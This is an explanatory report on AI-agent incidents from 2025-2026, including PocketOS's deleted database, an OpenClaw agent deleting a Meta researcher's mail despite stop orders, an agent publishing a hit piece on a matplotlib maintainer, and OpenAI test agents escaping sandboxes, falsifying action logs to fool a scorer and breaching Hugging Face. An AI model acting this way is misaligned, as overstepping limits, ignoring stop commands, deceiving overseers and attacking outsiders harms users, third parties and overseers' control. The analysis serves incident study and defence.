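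The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits. The API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours and let the customer cancel it.

Railway kept the customer's backups in the same volume as the data. Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The most recent copy he could restore himself was three months old.

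By his account, the deletion took nine seconds. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so PocketOS noticed quickly but had no way to undo the damage.

It is less clear whether anyone had told the agent not to do this. Crane had set explicit safety rules for the project, and Cursor supplies its own. In its "confession", which deserves no more trust than the one from Replit's agent, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands. Git is the program most programmers use to record versions of their code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The rule's exact wording therefore didn't cover the deletion, although the rule was an unenforced boundary if read for its purpose. The token was more clearly an unenforced boundary, because Crane meant it only for domains and no software limited it to that use.

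### Which single change would have broken the chain

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, but admitted that its token page hadn't made the choice obvious.

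Railway is right that Crane overstated this, but its answer doesn't fully solve his problem. A token tied to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have managed the domains, which presumably belonged to the live service. Managing them would have required a token with access to production, which could still have deleted the production volume unless Railway also limits which operations such a token allows. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. The only fine-grained permissions Abdelwahab mentions are for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf.

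An agent can complete a confirmation step, such as typing a volume's name, as easily as it can type the rest of the command. Crane therefore asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. That would have worked here, but it would also hold up the scripts that delete temporary volumes many times a day, and Railway built its API for such scripts.

PocketOS could have kept its own backups in a separate place. These would not have prevented the outage, but a copy from the previous night would have left Crane with one day of bookings to reconstruct instead of three months.

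The best single change was to extend the 48-hour delay on deletions made through Railway's website to those made through its API. With that delay, Crane could have cancelled this deletion within minutes of noticing it, whichever token the agent found and whatever it assumed about staging. The delay also protects customers who misunderstand the permissions. Railway made the change within about a week. Its aim, according to *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), was to keep a faulty script or an overzealous agent from destroying data with one command.

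Somebody still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, which is easy with a booking system and harder with an archive that nobody opens. Railway's delay also applies only to deleting the volume, so it doesn't stop an agent from logging in to the database and deleting the records one table at a time.

### Conflicting reports of the task and the loss

Press reports gave at least two other versions of what the agent was doing. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), PocketOS had assigned the agent an "infrastructure optimisation", and it misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Business Today attributes this version to Crane, but his post contains no such command. Railway also wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, even though it would have benefited from being able to point to such a command.

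PocketOS's coding agent was working on a task in staging, but it had access to a token that worked in production, so the two environments were less separate than PocketOS thought. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* is therefore half right to fault PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure rather than keeping it to a test environment.

The reports of the loss differ mainly because they date from different days. By Saturday 25 April, Crane had restored the three-month-old backup, but car rental customers were arriving to collect vehicles and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. It evidently came from one of the off-site copies Railway keeps for disasters such as a data-centre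 failure. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full".

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The data loss turned out to be temporary. The 30-hour figure seems to come from Crane's remark that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were working again by then, but with large gaps in their records.

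### What Railway, Cursor and Anthropic said

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied on X that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company later conceded most of the design faults. It now delays both deletions made through the API and the deletion of backups, and it promised to make clear what each token can do.

Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's own tools for agents. He wrote that the Railway Agent, an assistant built into its website, stages destructive operations for the user to review. He also wrote that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" when using another tool, which offers outside agents a fixed set of commands. A fixed set of commands rules out some errors, but an agent can still run a permitted command on the wrong database. In the Railway forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo reported asking "the integrated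 AI agent" to analyse a connection error. The user said it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. This is one person's account, and it is unclear whether it came before or after Railway's changes. If it is accurate, the review step either wasn't in place or didn't prevent the deletion.

Crane accused Cursor of selling safety it didn't deliver. He quoted its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails", which were supposed to protect against commands that could destroy production environments. He also cited a bug in Cursor's Plan Mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands despite being told to stop. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

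The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, put more of the blame on PocketOS. Its writer pointed out that guardrails don't apply to commands the user has pre-approved, and that people pre-approve commands all the time. Crane didn't say how his team had configured Cursor's approvals. If the team had pre-approved the general-purpose program that the agent used to contact Railway, the deletion wouldn't have needed separate approval in Cursor.

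### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026 a hobbyist developer lost a website's production database within about ten minutes of connecting Claude Opus 5 directly to it. The task was to rework some comparison pages, but the developer had also allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure by itself. The details come from the developer's own Reddit post. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest retelling.

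The agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's structure and stores them as a series of files called migrations. Older versions of Prisma work out what the structure should look like by emptying a disposable second database, called a shadow database, and replaying all the migrations in it. The agent ran a comparison command and gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database.

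All 22 tables were affected. The site lost its user records, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then started rebuilding the database structure from outdated migration files. Two tables vanished because those files had never included them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The program had no confirmation step. Will Madden, of the company that makes Prisma, explains that it wipes a shadow database on every run because that is what the database is for. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) calls such losses "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database, but removing that step does prevent this accident. A database account without permission to delete tables would also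 have prevented it, whatever address the agent typed.

### Losses on personal computers

Personal computers usually have no separate production account to protect. Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a user's disk partition, a section of a disk that appears as a separate drive. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, reportedly removed a user's family photographs. Both cases rely on the affected user's account.

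Several other cases involve Claude. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory, which holds all of a user's own files, for a temporary backup and deleted it (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). Another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website.

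An agent that tidies folders needs permission to move files, and on most computers the same permission lets it delete them. A separate user account that can open only the folder being tidied would limit the damage, as would a backup disk that stays unplugged while the agent works.

### The lost season of The Challenge Sverige

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show The Challenge from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff's backup system had failed, so the editors have to start again.

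TV4's explanation changed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The show's spokesperson first described a technical fault. Then TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said no "independently acting" AI agent had been involved. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

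Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* describes Lindqvist as stopping short of ruling AI out, but Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes her as calling the claim untrue. Her earlier wording would still fit an agent that deleted the files because of a badly phrased instruction, since a company could call that human error too. But TV4 has flatly denied the claim, which comes from anonymous sources, and no logs have been published. Both sides accept only that the backup failed, so the case doesn't belong among the established ones.

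### Could a careless employee have done the same?

Amazon said that its misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with "manual action". This is plainly true of the final step. Railway's API would have run the same command if Crane had sent it himself, and Prisma would have emptied the same database if a person had pasted the wrong address. If TV4 is right about Mastiff, a person lost a whole television season with no agent involved.

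But weak access controls don't cause an accident like this unless someone also takes the harmful step, and the agent at PocketOS reached that step in an unusual way. An employee with a login problem in staging could, in principle, search unrelated files for a colleague's token and use it to delete a disk. Very few would, and an employer would probably treat it as misconduct rather than carelessness. Employees know roughly what a colleague's token is for, and they know they will have to explain themselves. Permissions that are too wide can therefore exist in a company for years without causing harm, because the staff never think of using them.

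Writing about Railway's customers, Abdelwahab says that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. People also know that production matters more than staging, even when the API treats the two alike.

When a database tool refuses a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the refusal. This gives a person a chance to reconsider, but Madden argues that an agent trying to finish its task just adds the option. He cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. When Prisma detects an agent, it now blocks its own most destructive commands until a human consents.

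The number of actions matters too. If a person and an agent each ruin something once in every 10,000 risky commands, a person who runs ten such commands a week will do it about once in 20 years, while an agent that runs 1,000 a week will do it about five times a year. Nobody appears to have published real error rates for employees and agents with the same access, so the size of the difference is unknown.

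In the July database case, Claude Opus 5 reportedly stopped, but the tables were already empty. It wrote that it had to check for damage and then told the developer that the database was gone. This casts doubt on a difference Abdelwahab describes, that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse.

Amazon's remedy is right, but its explanation of the cause is less convincing. Narrower permissions and a second reviewer would protect a company from both careless engineers and agents. Agents make these safeguards more urgent because they are much more likely to try permissions that nobody was using. They also make review harder, since a colleague who can study two production changes a day may start approving them unread when an agent submits 200.

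Several of the fixes take the dangerous credential away from the agent. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with a database's credentials from connecting and running any command. Prisma plans a service that would keep those credentials itself. The agent would submit a proposed change, and the service would make a backup and then apply the change. Customers could also have the service test the change on a copy of the database first.

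## Personal agents in inboxes and public projects, early 2026

Most of the agents that deleted databases in 2025 and 2026 were working on a company's software. By early 2026 many people were running a general-purpose agent at home and connecting it to their own mail, files and accounts. A popular choice was OpenClaw, an open-source program previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to Gizmodo. In February one OpenClaw agent deleted mail from a Meta researcher's inbox without permission, and another published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code.

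### Who deploys a personal agent

OpenClaw's maintainers write the software around the model, which comes from another organisation, but they don't run the software for anyone. The person who installs OpenClaw decides which accounts it can reach, what its instructions are and whether anyone watches it, so that person is the deployer and usually the only user. The AI Incident Database likewise lists an "unknown deployer" for the agent that attacked the programmer, meaning the anonymous person who ran it.

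A personal agent has only one supervisor, who may be asleep or away, whereas a company can have a colleague review an agent's changes or an engineer on call to respond to alarms.

OpenClaw keeps some of its standing instructions in text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The default version tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", so the agent can rewrite some of its own instructions.

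### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and tried it on a test inbox. It worked well there for weeks, and she came to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

Yue then connected the agent to her real inbox, which was much larger. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent began deleting mail anyway. She described the episode on X on 22 February.

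The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Gizmodo wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, which doesn't fit that figure if the inbox was as large as she said. It is less clear whether she lost the emails for good. Wang and colleagues describe them as "irreversibly deleted", but HackerNoon says the agent "bulk-trashed" them, and Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

Yue had stated the approval rule clearly, but nothing enforced it, and the agent's connection to the mailbox allowed deletion. Gmail also lets programs connect with read-only access. With that access, the agent could still have suggested deletions, which was all Yue had asked for.

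### How a summary can lose an instruction

Yue blamed context compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the software has a model summarise the conversation so far, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original text.

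Suppose the context window holds 100,000 words and the average email is 200 words long. The agent can read about 500 emails before the software has to compact the conversation. A test inbox of 50 emails is too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful testing would not show what happens afterward.

The summary usually keeps the goal, progress and next steps, because the agent needs them to continue. It may drop an instruction such as "wait for my approval", which the agent can continue without. After compaction, the model might have a list of emails to consider deleting and a note that the user wants old mail cleared out, but no mention of approval. It would then be likely to delete the emails.

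*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that an agent can often recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. In records of real user-agent sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Yue's explanation is plausible. The agent followed her rule with a small inbox and broke it with a large one. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar inbox test in which agents deleted mail without approval only after compaction. But a test on another inbox can't establish what happened on her Mac mini.

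The instruction may instead have survived but lost influence in a long conversation, as may have happened with Bing's chatbot. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes lost safety rules to compaction, but it also cites work by Gamage that found models followed prohibitions less as conversations grew. Gamage attributed this to the model's attention being spread over more text. An investigator would need the summary that the software wrote to tell which explanation fits Yue's case. Compaction is the likely cause if her instruction is missing from the summary, but if it is there, the model deleted the mail despite having the instruction.

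The agent later admitted violating her instructions and apologised, but this is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's confession.

The cause affects which fixes would work. Storing the user's rules separately and adding them back after each compaction would restore lost instructions, but might help less when the model ignores a rule that is still in its context. A read-only connection would have protected the inbox in either case.

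### "STOP OPENCLAW"

Yue was on her phone when she saw the deletions. HackerNoon quotes the messages she sent: "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going through her accounts. She wrote that she had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". She killed the agent's processes there.

A typed stop message can fail in at least two ways. The software may hold it until the agent has finished its current series of actions, or it may pass the message on at once and the model may still produce another deletion request. It is unclear which of these happened to Yue. Killing the processes worked because it ended the loop that carries out the model's requests. A stop button on a phone could do the same if the software acts on it directly instead of leaving the decision to the model.

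Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control of a system generally did so through a different channel from the one they used to instruct it. In one of their older cases, a German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music ended only when police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it.

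Yue noticed the problem quickly but had no working way to stop the deletions until she reached the computer. A user who was away from home would have had to watch them continue.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. According to Shambaugh's account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), AI-written contributions had become a burden, and the project now required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

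In February an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The maintainers had set that task aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than writing the code himself would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the change was too fragile to include.

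The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words about Shambaugh, dated 11 February. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying comment, in which the agent told him to "Judge the code, not the coder". According to Shambaugh's first article, partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. It accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts.

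The post persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Then the news site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

The agent published an apology, but left the original post online and went on submitting code to other projects.

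### The operator's account

The person running MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder reported. Shambaugh published much of the operator's statement. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and propose the fixes to the maintainers. The operator also had it set its own reminders, look for replies and blog frequently, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

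When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. The operator also wrote in the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but presumably meant "did not", since the line comes between two denials.

The operator's version of SOUL.md contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Under a heading about the only real rule, it prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, then added "Everything else is fair game". It did not mention researching critics or publishing accusations against them, so this is best classed as a missing boundary. The rule against being an asshole is too vague to give a model much guidance or for software to check, though one could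 argue that the attack broke it, which would make it an unenforced boundary.

To limit some risks, the operator ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the operator's own, and gave it its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent needed public accounts to contribute code and could use them to publish anything else. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

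### Did the agent act alone?

If the operator ordered the post, this is a case of misuse rather than of an agent exceeding its scope. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

Shambaugh relied partly on activity records from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. They show the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. He also thought the research and writing had happened too fast for a human. This is good evidence that software produced the post, but weaker evidence about who asked for it, since the operator could have sent a one-line order at any time. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that an owner could easily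 prompt one to do it.

The agent commented that its operator gave it guidance on dealing with maintainers only after the matplotlib incident. But it also claimed in connection with this comment that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying heavily on the comment.

The operator's conduct is mixed evidence. Someone who wanted to troll maintainers would probably have continued after the first post attracted so much attention, but the agent attacked nobody else. However, the operator is anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down their part and released no complete logs. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable for evidence this incomplete, though it is only one person's.

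It is also unclear who wrote the combative personality. Some lines in SOUL.md have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI-generated text. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post, and may have picked up material there. The file contained an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change, but nothing in the operator's account suggests the software enforced this. A version history of the file would show what the operator wrote and what the agent added.

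### An unapproved answer inside Meta

In early 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to an internal incident report seen by The Information.

The answer was wrong, and an employee followed it. For more than two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company data they were not authorised to access, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

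Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". ITPro reports that the exposed material included sensitive user data. Both statements could be true if employees could open the data but nobody misused it. According to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*, Meta also stressed that the agent had taken no technical action except posting the advice and that a person had made the harmful change.

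That is a fair description of the final step, but it leaves out the purpose of approval. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer would have had a chance to spot the error before anyone acted on it. The agent exceeded its scope by posting the advice, not by making an ordinary error in it. The published accounts don't establish whether the engineer had told the agent to wait or had assumed that it would, so the boundary may have been unenforced or missing. Read-only access to the forum would have been enough for the analysis.

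### What the owners wanted to control

Yue wanted the agent to ask her before deleting anything. Software could have enforced that by holding each proposed deletion in a queue until she approved it. The queue would have kept working after compaction because it would not have depended on the model still having her instruction. The same arrangement would have worked for Meta's engineer.

An approval queue would have helped Shambaugh less. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't want to answer questions, and might have approved the post unread or switched the queue off. Shambaugh had the most reason to object, but he had no access to the agent's controls. He could close its code request, which he did, and appeal publicly to an owner he couldn't identify. Giving an agent fewer tools would help more when its owner prefers not to watch it. The operator could have let MJ Rathbun submit code and reply to technical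 comments without giving it a blog. That would have removed the easiest place to publish a long attack, though the agent could still have insulted maintainers in its replies.

After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator first tried to correct it with another instruction, "you should act more professional", which was about as vague as the rule in SOUL.md. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then went inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online to preserve the public record.

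## Test agents that reached real organisations, April to July 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents that AI developers were testing acted on the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests and had not been asked for permission. The developers were evaluating the agents or running them internally, not supplying them to customers, so each developer was also the deployer. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

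### A hacking test with 898 tasks

In July OpenAI used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

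The agents in the attack ran on two models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95% of them ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, in a test configuration with reduced safeguards.

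OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. OpenAI instructed them to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach a shared internal service that supplied these. That service connected the otherwise separate sandboxes.

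### Warnings from May to early July

The incident began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a way round the block and tried to reach the internet through the package service, but it failed and left a file behind.

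Four days later another agent was missing a file and deliberately left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, without having to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

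On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents used the service so heavily that the service crashed late on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control and took the service offline.

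OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it had found, started a fresh copy of the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The June alarm was one it failed to act on. Monitoring had caught the strange traffic, and responders had linked it to the right test two weeks before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The July repairs closed particular holes but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart.

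### A message board and an imaginary examiner

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when the tests resumed. On the evening of 8 July one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing else in the target program used the output of the flawed code. It had noticed that other agents were using the same package service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

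The agents worked out the flags within hours without breaking into the target programs. They could simply have submitted them, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would review the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The rule about using only the intended flaw was therefore an unenforced boundary. The agents believed that somebody enforced it, but instead of following it they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and this search eventually led them to Hugging Face. If they had known that nobody was checking, OpenAI would probably have got some inflated test scores, and the agents might have left Hugging Face alone.

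Agents coordinated much of the work. One agent with a large remaining budget of computing time sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents relayed some of them. It had recruiters find agents whose budgets had nearly run out and persuade them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One agent received approval for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Several of these volunteers crashed or ended their runs while providing information to the rest. An agent that cares only about its own score has a reason to avoid risky experiments, but agents on the board often took those risks to help "peers".

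Some agents also learned to falsify the log of their actions, so that it showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents said their purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A reviewer who read only the command log would still be misled.

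### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Agents began looking for Hugging Face login details so they could search there for records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one agent found working credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July it got a Hugging Face server to disclose information that should have stayed private. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's live systems.

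Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Some may have helped only briefly before returning to other work.

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines. They collected production credentials, viewed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private repository under a harmless-looking description, but the change never became part of the company's software.

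On the way, the agents also stored files in somebody's account at an unnamed storage provider. They took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised.

The attack shrank early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but couldn't establish which one. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI stopped them because of the attack. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

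OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' purpose. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on learning how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions for 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since an old record can reveal both an answer and how the scorer judged it. In either case, the agents were trying to get a passing score in a way OpenAI had ruled out.

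### What the agents wrote before acting

In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He had the impression that it mapped out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read suggest that some agents knew they were exceeding their authorisation. The transcripts include the models' chains of thought, the text a model generates before it acts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part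 of its assignment.

Carreira may still be right that the agents had no destructive intent. One agent found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another used the message board to propose emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but a fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access.

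At least one agent recognised another agent's uploads as malicious and refused to get involved. The investigators found that ethical objections very rarely stopped the other agents.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Even agents capable of getting into another company's servers did not look for a way to contact their own developer. A clearly marked reporting channel in the sandbox might still have helped by making reporting easy when an agent was considering it.

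These passages are better evidence than the "confessions" of the Replit and PocketOS agents, because the models wrote them before or during the actions. They show that the relevant limit was in the text the model was working from, but not that each line caused the action that followed it. The finding that agents often described their conduct as out of bounds comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it gives no reliable rate for all 700 attackers.

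### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22% of the total. Yet OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up the remaining 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives a fair comparison:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear among those discussed.

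The explanation is probably that an agent with a solvable task can finish it, while one with an impossible task keeps trying. If that agent has been trained not to give up, it runs out of permitted methods long before its time is up. The package service is an obvious place to look in ExploitGym, because an agent attacking a program often has a use for another version of it. There the agent finds messages from other agents in the same position.

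But the ratio doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour, because some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very hard. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 198 unsolved tasks, perhaps because the estimate is too high or because some tasks were counted as solved when a model got the right flag by another route.

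Time is another possible cause. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Hard tasks keep agents running longer, whether or not a solution exists, which gives them more time to find the board. Agents with solvable tasks also leave earlier and have less time to post. To separate the effect of time from that of unsolvable tasks, OpenAI could run the same agents for the same length of time with and without the unsolvable tasks.

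The ratio also doesn't give the chance that an agent with such a task will misbehave. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have received an unsolved one. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group would never have joined. An impossible task evidently made joining much more likely, but most agents that got one seem to have stayed off the board.

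The May incidents support the idea that blocked tasks matter, since they involved a spreadsheet and a missing protein file rather than hacking tests. OpenAI also found that some training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

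OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents to occur together. All three had already appeared in OpenAI's own training runs in May, though the combination on this scale may have been new.

Developers should remove broken tasks from tests. OpenAI tries to fix them, but says it is difficult to guarantee that every problem in a large training run has a proper solution. It would therefore also make sense to let agents report that a task can't be done, and to give them credit when they are right. Agents face impossible tasks outside the laboratory too. The PocketOS agent, for example, ran into a credential that didn't work and went looking for another one.

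### Would the product safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI stresses that the agents lacked the protections it gives to customers. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when the agents had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's Codex product. OpenAI also ran a separate reviewing model on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

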